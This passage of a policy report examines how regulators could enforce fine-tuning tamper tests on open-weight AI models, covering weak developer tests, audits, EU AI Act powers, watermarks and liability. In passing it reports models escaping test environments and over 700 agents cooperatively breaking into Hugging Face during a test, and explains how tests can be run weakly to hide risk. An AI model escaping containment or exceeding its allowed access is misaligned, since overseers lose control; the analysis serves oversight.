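An accurate certificate for the filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues would cover only fine-tuning on one named dataset of 305 million tokens, with about $150 of chip time, no rewriting of the weights and no documents supplied at run time. It would be based on four failed attempts, all by the team that built the safeguard. A regulator could use it to compare models tested in the same way, but not to assume that an attacker with $200 would fail.

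## Whether a requirement could be enforced

A certificate for a safeguard usually relies on claims by the team that built the safeguard, and the results of a legally required test would mostly come from the model's developer. A regulator could fairly easily make developers run a specified test and publish the result. It would be harder to ensure that they had tried hard to find the worst case, and the regulator could do very little about copies that other people had already downloaded and changed.

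### What developers report now

Few developers publish anything a regulator could check. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six organisations said something about selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test, for gpt-oss, and none of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing copies. The group also found no tampering tests for the image and video models it checked, which people often use for deepfakes.

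Casper and colleagues warn that a lack of published results doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests. The developer may have kept the results private, or may have skipped the tests because the methods are immature. Outsiders can't tell which, but a duty to disclose would at least settle that.

Z.AI was more cautious with a later model, GLM-5.3, which it released in stages in 2026, citing dual-use risks, according to Tse and colleagues. Selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But Tse and colleagues don't mention any fine-tuning tests or give any results. Z.AI helped write the framework that calls such tests necessary, so if it releases its own models without them, a recommendation probably won't make the tests routine.

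### Why a low score can hide a weak test

A developer has reason to prefer a weak test, because a low score lets it release the model sooner, with fewer safeguards and less bad publicity. The regulator sees only the score, so it can't tell whether the test was weak or the model really is hard to make dangerous.

A developer could make a model look safer than it is without lying. Suppose a fine-tuning attack works on a model with only one in ten of the possible settings for training speed, length and data. A team that tries three settings at random has a 27% chance of finding one that works, while a team that tries 40 has a chance of more than 98%. Both can truthfully report the highest result they found, and the first team will usually report that the attack failed. A team that wanted a low score could also choose poor training data, or a scaffold that stops after the first error.

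A worst-case test of an AI model is partly a search by skilled people, and an inspector can't easily see how hard they searched. Most product tests leave less room for a half-hearted effort. In a crash test, for example, the rules fix the speed and the barrier, so the car maker can't do much to soften the crash.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For a compute-aware test, a provider could disclose which attacks its team considered and rejected, how many settings it tried and why it stopped. This would take little work and help reviewers spot a cursory test, but it wouldn't prevent a company from making a poor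 choice and disclosing it.

Regulators could also have developers commit to a description of the attacker before testing, as Zhang recommends. That stops a company from redefining the attacker after a bad result, unless it has already tested attackers privately and committed to whichever did worst. Similarly, the EU's Code of Practice lets companies choose the level of risk they will accept but requires them to fix it in advance (CSET, 2025). However, companies have to publish summaries of their reports only in limited circumstances, so outsiders will often be unable to check this.

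### Ways to make weak tests harder to hide

The simplest remedy is a minimum budget. A regulator could require the developer to spend at least $50,000 attacking its own model, and check the records of chip use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil-society groups and several researchers and politicians. They complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

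However, a team could meet any budget by running the same weak attack a thousand times, so a better rule would also require a variety of attacks. *TamperBench* used nine attacks with 40 settings each, or 360 runs per model. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost roughly $150 a run, and 360 runs at that price would cost $54,000. Testing a model ten times the size would cost about $540,000, around half a percent of a $100 million training budget but a serious expense for a small company.

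In principle, a developer could prove that it had done the required testing. Researchers are developing cryptographic proofs that a training run followed a stated procedure, but Casper and colleagues say these take far too much computing for full-scale training. Testing a model with a fine-tuning attack takes much less computing than training it, so proofs might become practical for these tests sooner. They would show that the developer had run the attack it described, but not that the attack was well designed.

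A regulator could instead ask for proof that the score had levelled off, so that the developer couldn't stop testing while it was still rising. But the score from a poor attack also levels off, often earlier than the score from a good one, and a flat curve doesn't show what a better method could do. Some curves are also still rising at the largest compute budgets testers have tried.

Small sets of tasks also make flatness hard to measure. By the standard that McFadyen and colleagues use, a score may rise by no more than about 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of the budget. With five runs on each of 71 tasks, each extra success adds 0.28 points, so the curve counts as flat with one extra success but not with two. Even with no extra successes, the true gain could plausibly be as high as 0.8 points, and that figure understates the uncertainty because it treats the 355 runs as independent.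 A developer could therefore pass or fail by luck, whether or not it was acting honestly.

Audits address the problem more directly. Tse and colleagues say that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights and internal states, because attackers will have it. An auditor could repeat a sample of the developer's runs, which would catch invented results but would not show whether the developer had chosen weak attacks. To check that, the auditor has to attack the model independently.

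Suppose the auditor gets the same budget as the developer. If the developer reported 35% and the auditor reaches 60%, the regulator has evidence that the developer's test was weak and could fine the developer for a gap that large. The developer would have a reason to search hard, because the audit might find any attack it missed. The rule would need some tolerance, since a second team will sometimes do better by luck, and it should exclude methods that became public after the developer's test.

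An audit of this kind roughly doubles the cost of testing, though a regulator could limit the expense by auditing only a random share of releases. It also requires people who are good at attacking models, many of whom work for the companies they would be auditing. If the developer picks and pays the auditor, it may not rehire a tough one. Every outside team that handles unreleased weights also creates another place they could be stolen from.

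Shared test suites would make results comparable and save small developers from designing their own attacks, but a law couldn't yet rely on them alone. Casper and colleagues say that no existing framework covers the full range of tampering, and that testers measure attacks in different units, such as steps, tokens or computing power.

A fixed suite also encourages developers to prepare for exactly those attacks. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a standard laboratory emissions test because their software detected it, but they polluted far more on the road. An AI developer could get a similar result without deliberate cheating by training the model until it resisted all nine attacks in the suite, even though an attack outside the suite might still work.

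Regulators could test models with unpublished attacks, as Che and colleagues did with some from AISI. But a company that faces a fine for failing a secret test will reasonably want to see it, so the regulator would have to disclose each attack after a decision and keep paying for new ones. The most workable arrangement is probably a public suite of attacks with a minimum compute budget for everyone, plus occasional audits that include attacks the developer hasn't seen.

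### The danger of the test itself

These evaluations require someone to make and store a dangerous model, which could be stolen. If the developer is about to publish the original weights, a thief who steals the modified version saves only the cost of the modification. That saving is trivial if the model has only had its refusals removed, but could be large if it has had $1 million of extra training in biology. If the original is available only through the developer's servers, the thief gets a model that no outsider could have made.

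Deleting the modified weights after the test is safest, but then an auditor has to recreate them from the recipe. The recipe is also hazardous, but companies can't throw it away. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories to the code must keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years. A rule could let developers keep the modified weights in a secure facility until the audit ends, then require them to delete the weights and restrict access to the recipe.

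Tests can also go wrong while running. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) describes how more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models worked together to break into Hugging Face during a test. A duty to retrain models for hacking would therefore need to include rules on isolating them. Testers can reduce the danger by replacing the real tasks with harmless stand-ins, but this makes the tests less realistic.

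### Who could check

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

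| Power under the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to many companies in late August, and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model itself, with outside experts if it wishes | None reported |
| Article 93 | Request corrective measures, including restrictions on the market | None reported |
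| Article 101 | Fine the provider | None reported |

Under *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model only if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A tampering test reported in too little detail to check might well leave the Office without enough information to judge compliance.

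The provider then has to give access through an API or other technical means, including source code. For a test with fine-tuning, the Commission would also want the weights. CMS, a law firm, says a draft of a more detailed regulation allowed the Commission to demand weights and access to the computers that host a model. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the draft's broad access powers. The final regulation has applied since August 10, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises it as covering the technical means of access, the selection of independent experts, and the procedure for fines.

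So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

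On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the Commission always requests information first and could then investigate. She said the earlier requests covered companies' use of outside experts to test their models, and she didn't mention fine-tuning or attackers' budgets.

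It would be unfair to expect a fine within four months of the powers taking effect, but the episode shows how much the Commission depends on what companies tell it, even about widely reported events. It would probably depend on them even more to learn about weak safety tests, which don't get news coverage.

The AI Office is building its own expertise. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and has set up a tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool could matter a great deal here, because a team's own members are the people most likely to know that it held back in a test. Several governments think Europe needs more. Finland and Estonia have called for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, and Hungary wants a team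 of evaluators with security clearance. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has also proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

How often the Commission checks matters as much as the size of the fine. If it audits one release in ten, and an audit always exposes a weak test, a fine of F deters a company only if

0.1 × F > G

where G is what the company gains from the weak test. A €300 million fine would deter a company that stood to gain less than €30 million, which might not cover the value of releasing a major model a few weeks before a competitor. A €15 million fine would deter only gains below €1.5 million. The threat of losing access to the EU market would add to this for companies that sell there.

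American measures rely more on private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Their value will depend on what auditors check, because an auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own plan would pass the company even if the plan called for a weak test. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies certify AI models and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. Such bodies might compete by being lenient, since developers could choose between them. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors, which could help with conflicts of interest but wouldn't require anyone to run a tampering test.

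In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The signatories include Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, which all had models in Casper and colleagues' survey. Of these three, only OpenAI reported a tampering test. An auditor appointed under the accord could ask Google and Nvidia about tampering tests, but the companies can ignore the auditor's advice without breaking any law.

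### Developers outside the regulator's reach

All ten organisations in that survey have their headquarters outside the EU, five in the United States, four in China and one in South Korea. The AI Act still applies to them if they put a model on the EU market, and providers based outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's requests in August, and that the requests don't establish any breach.

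The Commission has leverage over a company that sells services in Europe. CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions because each costs so much, so one strict regulator could influence the models available everywhere. A tampering test doesn't require training a separate model, so a company could run it only for one market, but once it has published the results in Europe, everyone can read them.

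The Commission has much less leverage over a laboratory that only publishes weights and earns nothing in the EU. The laboratory may have no assets there from which to collect a fine. The Commission could try to have the official download removed, but people in Europe could still use a copy hosted elsewhere.

Cooperation between governments would help more than a larger fine. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. China might be closer to this position than it seems. Tse and colleagues report that a Chinese national standards committee wants open-source developers and communities to agree on shared rules and inform users of risks. A common test specification would be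 a modest first step, because governments could agree on how to measure the risk without agreeing on how much to accept.

### Copies that nobody can recall

If a regulator discovers that a test was weak only after the developer has published the weights, a fine can punish that developer and deter others, but the model stays in circulation. Tse and colleagues accept that if a published model proves unacceptably dangerous, the response has to shift to the platforms, companies and users around it.

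The duty therefore has to take effect before publication. A law could require the developer to file its results several weeks before it releases the weights, with enough detail for the regulator to decide whether to audit. Staged releases such as GLM-5.3's leave time for this, because outside testers get the model before the public does. The law would also have to define when an old test no longer counts. Tse and colleagues suggest retesting the affected parts after any material change in the training data, later training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. The form of release matters most here, because a company might test a model as a paid service and publish its weights a year later.

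Publishing a model's weights helps enforcement in one way: anyone with the skills and a few chips can download them, repeat the developer's test and see whether the reported result was too low. The regulator needs nobody's permission to do this and can pay a university to do it. A developer that expects dozens of outsiders to check its figures within a month has more reason to be careful than one that keeps its weights private.

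Casper and colleagues say that several major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their safeguards in good faith, and that some hinder this testing with legal terms or technical obstacles. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Code of Practice forbids signatories from retaliating against such researchers as long as the researchers follow certain rules. A testing law could extend that protection to researchers who test models from companies that haven't signed.

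### Tracing modified versions

To hold a developer responsible for what others make from its model, a regulator first has to show that the harmful version came from that model. Sometimes this is easy because the uploader names the original model. When someone has hidden the origin, investigators can look for a watermark or compare the version's weights with the original's.

A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies a model or the text it produces. Some watermarks depend on the software that generates the text, so anyone who runs the model can turn them off. Developers can also build the signal into the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as fine-tuning, merging and compression can make current text watermarks undetectable. Some weight-based methods last longer but still fail against distillation or several kinds of tampering combined.

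Comparing weights works better for a single pair of models, and researchers have statistical tests that take little compute to check whether two models were trained independently. But mapping how all the models on a site like Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands of new models each day. Most methods also assume that a model has one parent, while merged models have several. A distilled model may share no weights with its source.

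Even an accurate test would produce many false accusations if a regulator applied it to every model on a platform. Suppose that a platform holds a million models, of which 1,000 descend from a particular release, and that a test detects 95% of the real descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the other models. It would flag 950 models correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so fewer than one in ten flagged models would be real descendants. Investigators can use such a test on a model they already suspect, but not to search a whole platform without further evidence.

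Tracing also identifies the original developer rather than the person who made the model dangerous. Hosting platforms may know more about that person, and Tse and colleagues see them as one of the main remaining points of control after release. Platforms can check who their users are and remove models. But the original developer's restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy, and anyone who expects a platform to intervene can share files privately.

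### Three duties of very different strength

A duty to run a specified test and disclose the result is the easiest requirement to enforce, partly because the regulator doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. A missing report or an invented number is a clear breach, and an auditor can repeat the runs. It is harder to prove that a company made only a half-hearted search for attacks that work, but minimum budgets, prescribed attacks and occasional independent attacks limit how much it can gain by doing so.

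A duty to keep the risk below a threshold is harder to enforce. Tests give only a lower limit on the risk, so a result above the threshold can prove a breach, but a result below it can't prove compliance. Even careful companies struggle to show that a risk is low enough. Zhang cites Anthropic's statement in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. A law that required companies to rule this out would either block most leading models or encourage companies to claim more confidence than their evidence supports.

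A legislature could avoid that by applying the threshold to the score on the specified test instead of the true risk. For example, the law could forbid a company to publish weights if the test score exceeded 50% with a $100,000 budget, and a court could apply that rule. But a company that found a successful attack would then lose a release, not just some reputation, so it would be much more tempted to run a weak test. A threshold of this kind therefore needs more audits than a disclosure duty does, and probably auditors the regulator chooses.

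A rule that made developers responsible for every later modification of their models would be nearly impossible to enforce. The regulator would have to trace the harmful version, show that the modification caused the harm, and collect from a developer that may be in another country and had no control over what happened. Tse and colleagues describe responsibility for modified open-weight models as unsettled even in principle. Companies within the regulator's reach would bear nearly all of the burden, and they could avoid it by not publishing weights, while developers elsewhere kept publishing theirs.

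A narrower liability rule could work for modifications that the required test covers. If a developer's own report shows that $200 of fine-tuning makes its model much better at breaking into hospital networks, the developer can't later claim that nobody could have foreseen such an attack. Under negligence law alone, a company might avoid creating this evidence by not testing, but a company with a legal duty to test wouldn't have that choice.
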